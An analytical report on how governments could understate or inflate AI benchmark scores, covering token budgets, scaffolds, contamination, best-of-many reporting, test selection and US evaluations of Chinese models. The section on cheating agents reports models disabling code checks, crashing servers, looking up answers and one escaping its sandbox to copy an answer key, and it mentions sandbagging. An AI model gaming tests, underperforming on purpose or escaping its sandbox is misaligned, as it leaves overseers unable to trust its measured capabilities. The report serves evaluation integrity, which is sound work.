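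The United States probably would not have believed Khrushchev if he had declared a small missile force. The Air Force was sure that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority, and would have assumed that he was hiding the rest. The CIA had warned in 1957 that the Soviet Union might try to look weak. American officials would have wanted the satellite photographs before accepting even an exaggerated figure.

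## How weak testing lowers a score

A government could get a low AI score without making anything up, by giving the model less computing power, fewer tools or only one attempt, and then declaring the result. The German navy, by contrast, had to make up a false tonnage and draught for each of its battleships to hide their weight.

Weak testing lets a state lower its score without any skill and without creating a false document, which strengthens the case that states will understate their AI capability. But testers often run weak tests for innocent reasons, so a state can easily declare a low score even if it has no wish to look weak.

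### One success in five attempts

If a test counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, a model that succeeds on one attempt in five scores 20% with one attempt, 36% with two, 67% with five and about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰) with ten.

Even a rival that knows how many attempts the testers allowed can't work out what the score would have been with a different number. One model might solve each of 100 tasks on a fifth of its attempts, while another solves 20 of them every time and the other 80 never. Both score 20% with one attempt per task. With ten attempts, the first model scores 89% and the second still scores 20%.

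*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much extra attempts raise scores. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They ran six American models on five benchmarks, with five runs per task, and let each model submit up to 999 answers in a run. Allowing more than one submission raised the average score by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark.

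That is far less than the 69 points in the example, probably because the models solved many tasks on the first try and could never solve others. Answers within one run also build on each other, so they are not independent. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, resubmitting added 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they did not. A hacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked, so a hacking test without feedback may understate what a model could do in a real attack.

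### The computing budget

Testers usually set the computing budget in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at budgets typical of published tests with scores at larger budgets.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
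| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests are small because the typical budgets are already large, but the budget still matters there. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those tests by about 25%. But on HealthBench, every model had stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, so a state would have to cut the budget a lot to lower its score much.

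States have much more room to understate capability on hacking tests, where a small token budget can lower the score. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks needed at least 10 million tokens. No model could finish The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated how long a hacking task, measured in human working time, the best models can complete with 80% reliability. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

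AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers joint work with the security firm Irregular, gives a rule of thumb that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. A tester who halved the budget three times, from 50 million tokens to about 6 million, would lower the score by about 16 points, which could be enough to bring it below a limit.

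A small token budget also hides progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Over the past year, the best models' hacking ability grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A government that declared a score every six months, always with the same small budget, would seem consistent while understating both how capable its models are and how fast they are improving.

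### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

The best-documented case of a scaffold changing a score comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules and goals a model must work out by playing. The fewer moves a model needs compared with humans, the higher its score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, built a plain scaffold to compare every company's models under the same conditions.

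In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with this scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. The scaffold also deleted the oldest moves once the record of the game grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, the same model scored 38.3%.

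ARC Prize later began reporting two results for some models, one with its standard scaffold and one with a "provider adapter" that lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize on the result, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports it alongside a similar gap for a Google model.

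| Model | Standard scaffold | Scaffold suited to the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of scaffold can change which company is ahead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard scaffold with 81.2%, according to Faisal. But ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2's best result as 97.72%, which is below GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%. If one state declared a standard score and its rival declared an adapted one, the comparison would be close to meaningless. The news site TNW has already made this mistake. It admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with an earlier model's 7.8% without mentioning that the scores came from different scaffolds.

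A government that declared 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra would be understating the model's score by about 30 points if the agreed rules allowed the adapter. It could correctly say that it had used the benchmark's standard method, which sounds more respectable than a method designed for one company's models.

ARC-AGI-3 may be an extreme case, because a player that forgets its reasoning after every move is badly handicapped. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the success rate on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, by almost 40%. The gain has shrunk since, though AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the test had become too easy.

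The wording of a prompt can also lower a score. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* says that the foundation reworded its standard prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes from one move to the next. A model that keeps no notes because the prompt did not invite it to will probably play worse.

Several of these choices together can lower a score unintentionally. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it noted that its own scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It thought the likely reasons were its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), its scaffold and its token budget. CAISI tested American models with the same scaffold and budgets, so their scores were probably low as well.

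Testers can also lower a score by using a setting that sounds like extra effort. In November 2026, researchers reported that GPT-6 Astra had raised the score of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, from 7.9% to 48.1% on a mathematics test by editing a tiny part of the model. They had run the original model in its "thinking" mode, and on 93% of the problems it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), someone else ran the unedited model with thinking switched off, its default setting, and it scored between 44% and 52%.

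### Safeguards and versions

Developers train their commercial models to refuse some dangerous requests, and tests count a refusal as a failure. Suppose a model could solve 87 of 100 hacking tasks but refuses 30 of those 87. Testers who leave the safeguards on will record a score of 57, which is a reasonable measure of what a casual criminal could get from the public version. But a government may be able to obtain a version without safeguards for its own hackers, so its rival needs to know that the model can solve 87. Even for criminals, 57 may be too low, since AISI's testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried.

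The version of the model also affects the result, because developers keep improving a model after they name it. In ARC Prize's results, the 10 September 2026 build of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle test, and the 17 October build scored 78.1%. If Beijing had declared 72.9% for V4.1 Flash at the end of October, it would have given a real score for a model of that name, but one about five points below the newer build's.

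A new version of a model can also pass a milestone that the previous one missed. Anthropic gave AISI two versions of its Mythos Preview model, and McFadyen and colleagues note that the later one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. A government that had tested only the earlier version could have truthfully said that Mythos Preview had not completed both.

### Poor effort, thrift and intent

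Suppose a state declares a hacking score that its testers got with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. The testers may not have known that a higher cap would raise the score, they may have wanted to save money, or the government may have told them to keep the score down. The declared score would be the same in all three cases.

AISI has tested models with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold, and acknowledged that this artificially lowers success rates. It set the limit because models otherwise succeeded so often that it could not calculate the longest tasks they could manage, and because it wanted to compare models under the same conditions. A government that wanted to understate its models' capability could copy the method and cite AISI as its authority.

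A government that could spend billions of dollars on AI has a weaker excuse than a small laboratory for limiting its tests to save money. ARC Prize had a testing limit of $10,000, and when Claude Opus 4.8 went over it on 55 games, the foundation said it would cap the cost of each game. But AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost only about $10 each on average. At that price, five runs on each of the 71 tasks in its hacking suite would cost about $3,550. Scaled up to a billion tokens per run, which some of the longest tasks may need, the total would be about $71,000.

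A weak test can also cost more than a strong one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score with the standard scaffold, 62.7%, cost about $26,000, while its 99.9% with the adapter cost about $19,000. With the adapter, the model used fewer tokens because it did not have to keep working out the same game.

Poor effort is a much better excuse for a low score. OpenAI had strong reasons to want a high score on ARC-AGI-3, and its engineers were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. If a model's developer can't tell at first why its score is low, a foreign intelligence service can hardly infer from a low score that it was deliberate.

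A weak test does little to prove that a state is trying to understate its AI's capability. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the state is trying to understate. A state that is trying will certainly use a small testing budget, but so will half of honest states. When the rival sees a small budget, it should raise its estimate to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46%. The rival has more reason to be suspicious, but the state is still more likely to be honest than not.

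The rival would learn more if it knew how the same laboratory ran its other tests. If the laboratory's engineers used 50 million tokens on the tests it advertised and 2.5 million on the one its government declared, carelessness would be a less likely explanation, since the engineers knew how to get a better result. Proving that the low score was deliberate would require something like a document showing that officials had seen a higher score and chosen the lower one. The German navy's 1938 memo was evidence of this kind, and prosecutors could read from it in court only because Germany had lost the war.

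*AI Sandbagging* showed that developers can also make a model underperform on chosen tests, so that even a well-funded and careful test would give a low score.

### How a rival could catch a low score

Weak testing is least useful to a state when outsiders can use the same model. Claude Opus 5 has an official score of 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. Strands Agents, a team that makes software for AI agents, reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that it got 99.95% from the same model with its own scaffold. The two results may come from different sets of games, so the scaffold may not account for the whole gap. But if a government had declared 30% for that model, a few outside engineers could have embarrassed it by publishing a much higher score.

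Outsiders can check a declared score most thoroughly when the developer lets anyone download the model, as many Chinese companies do. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on processors it controlled, using the settings that DeepSeek recommended. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. Without this precaution, a rival that tests the model badly may get the same low score that a state declared, and wrongly conclude that the declaration was honest.

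When a model stays inside a laboratory, the rival has to rely on the declaration's description of the test method. AISI recommends that testers publish their limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, so readers can tell a weak model from a constrained test. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts that companies will use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

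An agreement could go further and require scores at several budgets, which would show whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped. This would expose a state that had only cut the budget, but not one that had used a poor scaffold. With the standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort, 38.6% at medium, 54.8% at high, 59.3% at the next setting and 62.7% at the maximum. From those five results alone, the model would have seemed to be levelling off a little above 60%. With the adapter, it scored 98% even at low effort.

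A state also can't declare a score that contradicts what its rival already knows. GPT-5.6 Sol's result looked odd to OpenAI partly because the model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. A laboratory's earlier public models also set a rough minimum for the scores it can declare for its secret ones. If its last public model scores 75 on a hacking test and its secret successor would score 87, a declared score of 42 would not be believable, and even 70 would look strange. The state could plausibly hide about 12 points, the progress made since the last release. It could hide more if its companies stopped releasing their best models.

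## How tuning to the test raises a score

Testers can lower an AI score just by making less effort. Raising it above the full-effort figure takes extra work, but that work can be easy. In an experiment described in *CoEval* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, to memorise 200 published science questions. The model then got all 200 right, outranking OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which got 84.5%. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the small model scored 74%, below GPT-4o mini's 81%.

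Memorization explains only part of the gain. The training also raised the small model's score on fresh questions from 53% to 74%, so the model had learned something useful. *CoEval* attributes about 16 points of the model's score on the published questions to memorization. A state that tuned its model to an agreed test would probably get a similar mixture of real and false improvement.

### Leaked test questions

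Developers train on so much of the public web that they can hardly avoid including test questions in the training data, a problem called contamination. In 2024, researchers wrote a private version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), switching to the private version cut accuracy by up to 13% for some families of models. *M-GATE* (2026) says that nobody can undo contamination and that the risk grows as a test gets older. Two states that kept the same public test for five years would therefore be comparing less and less reliable scores.

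*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides newer, more direct evidence from tests of four Chinese base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training. Researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing. After answering, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers, and even copied a typing error from the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

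The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Correcting for leaked questions moves ERNIE from first place to last. The correction is too harsh, because a model could have solved some of those questions without having seen them. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100 to under 4, which is probably far below its real ability. Its true average is more likely to be between 68.6 and 85.2.

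Contamination does little harm to a comparison if every model has about the same amount of it. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared how 47 public models did on original test questions and on paraphrases of them. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. In models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose, leaked questions raised scores by about 19 points. Xiao and Cheng estimated from a simulation that the ranking would change much only if some models had an unfair advantage of about 16 points.

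Those 47 models were older, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the ERNIE result suggests that contamination has since become less even. Rival states also can't assume that contamination is equal in their laboratories. Even equal contamination would cause trouble if an agreement set a limit of 80, because a model with a real score of 75 might score 85 and trigger an inspection.

Paraphrasing the test questions does not reliably reveal whether a model was tuned to the test. Xiao and Cheng found that this method missed models trained on the paraphrases, though newly written questions revealed them.

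### Training on imitations

A developer can also raise a score without using any of the test's own questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied "semantic duplicates", training examples that are worded differently from a test question but teach a model enough to solve it. They searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a programming test. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the duplicates they found for one test and a smaller share for another.

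Researchers measured how much training on imitations of test questions raises a score. They split MuSR, a reasoning test, into two halves and trained three small models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which imitated questions from the first half. Although the models had seen neither the second half's questions nor imitations of them, they scored 10 to 11 points higher on that half than the same models trained on clean data.

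The effect varies between tests. On a test of logic puzzles, imitations barely helped, and one mixture lowered the score by more than eight points. The gains on MBPP carried over to HumanEval, where the score rose from 55% to 67%, so the training seems to have improved programming more generally.

The MuSR result suggests that keeping questions secret may not stop states from tuning to a test. If Beijing knew roughly what kind of tasks an agreed hacking test contained, Chinese laboratories could write thousands of similar ones, tune their models on them, and score higher on tasks the models had never seen.

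Testers can look for this kind of tuning by slightly changing familiar tasks. MaxxBench, for example, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports results for two Chinese models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved about 76% of the original tasks but 62.5% of the modified ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on both but dropped slightly more, from about 84% to 68%.

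Some of the drop may have occurred because the changes made the tasks harder, and the researchers did not run a model known to be clean for comparison. Another test provides stronger evidence against Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 9 of 63 tasks, the model mentioned marking rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one.

### Reporting the best of several

Suppose a laboratory has 20 versions of a model, each with a true score of 80% on a test, and measures each with a standard error of 2 points. By chance, some will score 78% and others 82% or more. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of the 20 will score on average about 1.87 standard errors, or 3.7 points, above the true score. By declaring that best result, the laboratory can report about 83.7% without any gain in ability.

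| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

The UK's AISI paid about $10 per run for its hacking tests. At that price, running 20 versions once on each of 71 tasks would cost about $14,000. A longer test would reduce the gain, since four times as many tasks would halve the standard error and so halve the excess to 1.9 points. The gain is also smaller if every version faces the same tasks, because an easy set then raises all their scores together and does not help one version stand out.

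In practice, the versions would also differ in ability. If their true levels had a standard deviation of 2 points too, the best score would be about 5.3 points above the average version's level, with half of that gap due to a real difference in ability and half due to luck.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site scores each model from these votes. Meta tested 27 private versions there before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they chose not to release.

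To see how much private testing could raise a score, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. They also ran simulations but reported the results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from 10 versions in another.

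LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gains depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. It also said that any developer could test privately, and that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

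LMArena is right about the simulation, but the overlapping margins don't support its argument, because reporting only the best of many scores favors versions with lucky errors. The identical copies had margins of roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. With errors that size, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible with more votes. Both sides had an interest in the answer, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard.

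On a website that ranks models by votes, new votes gradually correct a score that was high by luck. If a state declared a score once and did not retest the model, the score would stay too high. An agreement could prevent this by making each state name the exact version it will enter before an official test on new tasks. The state could still test 20 versions in private and enter the best, but luck in the private tests would not carry over to the official score.

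Entering many versions also gave companies more of the Arena's prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on data that was 70% from the Arena. It beat a rival model 49.9% of the time on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, compared with 23.5% when trained without Arena data. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. LMArena objected that an AI judge, rather than human voters, marks ArenaHard, so the result may overstate the benefit on the website. The experiment still shows a large gain on one test without a gain on another.

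### Choosing which tests to publish

A state that may choose which tests to report can make its model look better without changing it. Suppose the best American and Chinese models are equally able, and each independently has an even chance of coming out ahead on each of ten benchmarks. The chance that China's model leads on at least three is 1 − 56/1024, or about 95%, and the same is true of the American model. Either government could therefore nearly always publish three results in which its own model was ahead.

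AI companies already benefit from this freedom. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) noted that published coding results from one week in September seemed to put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind. He doubted this order because companies disclose so little about the tools, prompts and scaffolds behind such results.

The choice of test can also make the gap between two states' models look larger or smaller. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, leading models were within 30 points of each other on SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026 but spread over 70 points on DeepSWE. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. DeepSWE's tasks are newly written but also harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the model had trained on SWE-Bench Pro's tasks. A state that was behind would have good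 reason to propose SWE-Bench Pro, while its rival would have good reason to propose DeepSWE.

If the two states agreed on a fixed list of tests, neither could choose its tests after seeing the results, but each would negotiate for tests that suited its own models.

### Agents that cheat

An AI agent, which uses tools to work through a task in steps, can raise its score by cheating even if nobody at the laboratory wants it to. CAISI used an AI tool to search the records of its own past tests for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who reported the results for CAISI in 2025, distinguish between agents finding the answer instead of working it out and agents tricking the software that marks it.

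| Test | What the agents did | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | Looked up answers and walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Found newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Switched off checks in the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | Crashed the server instead of using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

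These are minimum figures. If they are close to the true ones, cheating raised the score by at most about five points on CVE-Bench and by less than half a point on each of the other benchmarks.

Other testers have found larger effects. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, reports that when the company Scale AI blocked its agents from Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%. NIST also cites researchers who built impossible versions of common tests, which an agent could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 got onto the internet during a hacking test in 2026 and copied the answer key.

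Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used cheats to get nearly perfect scores on eight well-known agent benchmarks without solving a single task, according to *How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks*. A score of 100 would be suspicious, but a state could raise its score less conspicuously by using the same cheats on ten tasks out of a hundred.

A state could also leave the loopholes open and call it an oversight. CAISI itself ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers ran it without, and noticed the difference only when it read their records. It now runs coding tests offline and limits hacking tests to approved websites. But a hacking test without internet access may understate what a model could do in an attack, because real hackers can use the internet.

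### What held-out tests fix

Held-out tasks deal well with leaked questions but are less effective against the other ways of raising a score.

| Way of raising the score | Do held-out tasks prevent it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | Yes, until the tasks leak | New tasks for each round |
| Training on imitations | Partly | Tasks of an unexpected kind |
| Reporting the best of several | Only if the state names the version first | A longer test |
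| Choosing which tests to publish | No | A list of tests agreed in advance |
| Cheating by agents | They prevent looking up answers, but not tricking the marking software | Reading the records of each run |

Held-out tasks also become less reliable with use. To test a model, a rival needs either a copy to run on its own computers or access to the developer's computers. China would be very unlikely to give the United States a copy of its best unreleased model, so American testers would have to send their tasks to Chinese servers, where engineers could save them. Even without the answers, those engineers could ask experts to solve the tasks and then train the next model on the solutions.

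Companies can also tune their models to Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues found that companies running their own models for the site could collect every prompt that users sent to those models. Old prompts were useful because some recur, and about 7% of those from December 2024 were sent again word for word in January 2025.

Testers could make tuning harder by using each task only once. With 100 tasks every six months, they would need 200 new ones a year, and good hacking tasks take skilled people a long time to write. Used tasks would still show the rival what kind of problem to expect, and the MuSR experiment suggests that this alone could raise a score by ten points. *M-GATE* mentions another remedy, requiring developers to guarantee that they will not train on the test. Rival states would have little reason to trust such a guarantee unless someone could check it.

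Checking for cheating creates a similar problem, because the records of a test reveal its tasks. NIST suggests that testers share the records for a representative sample of tasks and keep the rest secret. Two rival governments could probably accept that, though they would need a large sample to detect cheating as rare as CAISI found.

### How a state could overfit without ordering it

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Suppose the Chinese government, for reasons of prestige, announced that China should lead the world on the agreed hacking test within two years. Officials would fund laboratories whose scores went up, and managers would promote the engineers responsible. Some of the improvement would be real. But even if no minister told them to inflate the score, the engineers would also start practising on similar tasks and dropping projects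 that did not help it.

Contamination can happen even when developers try to prevent it. Olmo 3's developers filtered their data for test questions and had no national target to meet. Yet Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of a logic test, word for word, in one of the model's training sets. The developers have since fixed the error. Spiesberger and colleagues think most contamination of the kind they studied is accidental.

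Developers can also end up reporting the best of many scores through ordinary decisions. Singh and colleagues note that developers often finish a project with several candidate versions, each better at different things, and that a clear lead on a leaderboard can decide which one they release. If eight Chinese companies each tested 20 equally able versions and reported their best score, and Beijing then declared the highest of the eight, the declared score would be the best of 160. With a standard error of 2 points, it would be about 5.3 points too high on average, even though each company had reported a score it really got.

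The Chinese government would probably believe the figure. To find out that the figure was too high, it would need a second test that Chinese companies had never seen, and a reason to look for a lower score.

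## Governments' measurements of Chinese models in 2025 and 2026

The US government has tests that Chinese companies have never seen, and it has reasons to look for low Chinese scores. Since September 2025, CAISI has published evaluations of several Chinese models, including one with its British counterpart, AISI. These scores are the closest available evidence on how states declare results, though they are not declarations themselves, because the United States was measuring its rival's models instead of its own. The companies that built the models also published scores, and comparing the two sets shows how far apart two interested parties can be when they measure the same system.

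### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

CAISI's first report compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

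In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, which later built Kimi K3. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time but behind the leading American ones, by a margin that varied by subject.

| Test | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6% | 50.5% | 36.7% |
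| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0% | 56.2% | 54.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8% | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8% | 93.1% | 86.2% |

A Chinese official could have quoted the last two rows to argue that China had caught up, while an American official could have used the first row to argue that it was far behind. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1. That description fits the Cybench score, which did not change, better than the CVE-Bench score, which rose by 14 points.

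### Two months or eight

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI added that DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

CAISI inferred the two-month figure from DeepSeek's scores, and DeepSeek did not claim it. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company wrote that V4 Pro fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests, which suggested that it was "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind. This estimate was closer to CAISI's own than the two months inferred from DeepSeek's scores. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agents, V4 Pro came close to Claude Opus 4.5, which was about five months old. The company also published some unflattering results,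 such as 55.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, where the rival Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 58.6%.

CAISI's own results for V4 Pro and two American models were as follows.

| Test | Subject | Who made it | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | CAISI | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software | CAISI | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzles | ARC Prize Foundation | 79% | 63% | 46% |
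| SWE-bench Verified | Software | OpenAI | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science | OpenAI | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | University researchers | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | CAISI | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | CAISI | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | CAISI | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Estimated ability (points) | All | | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

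Two of these tests are held out. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, and CAISI keeps the tasks secret. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are "semi-private", meaning a few outside parties may have seen them.

On the first three tests, V4 Pro averages 41% and Opus 4.6 averages 56%. On the other six, V4 Pro averages 88% and Opus 4.6 averages 87%. Anyone could publish only the six and say that V4 Pro had matched an American model two months older, or publish only the three and say that it was much further behind. The choice of tests can therefore change the reported lag by months even if every score is correct.

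The first three tests are probably better for comparing the strongest models. All three models scored at least 92% on all three mathematics tests, which left little room for a much better model to score higher. But the first three tests are a small sample, and PortBench is imprecise, with a standard error of about five points on V4 Pro's score.

DeepSeek and CAISI also got different results on the same test, SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, while CAISI got 74% and 79%. V4 Pro therefore scored almost seven points lower under CAISI's method, and Opus 4.6 about two points lower. Some of this may be chance, since V4 Pro's score has a standard error of nearly three points. The scaffolds may also matter. DeepSeek used one it had built and allowed up to 500 steps, while CAISI used a general-purpose one with a fixed token budget.

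### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI combined the tests using an approach based on item response theory, which researchers developed for human exams. The method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats AI models as the students and test tasks as the questions.

A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the model's ability equals the task's difficulty, p is one half. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out.

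CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds on any given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). The difference in their success rates, in percentage points, depends on how hard the task is.

| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 51 |
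| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |

A government that wanted the gap to look small could therefore propose easy tasks.

CAISI's estimate for Opus 4.6 is 199 points above its estimate for V4 Pro, which makes Opus 4.6's odds of success about three times as high. This gap is disputed because DeepSeek's scores make the two models look level. CAISI's 95% margins are 28 points for V4 Pro and 27 for Opus 4.6, so the gap is too large to come from chance variation in the models' answers. However, those margins do not account for the choice of tests.

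The result also depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. It gave each of the five subjects equal weight, and each test equal weight within its subject. Across the nine tests in the table, the hacking test and ARC-AGI-2 therefore count for a fifth of the total each, and PortBench for a tenth, so the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst count for half. CAISI also ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking tasks, and used the statistical model to estimate its score of 32%.

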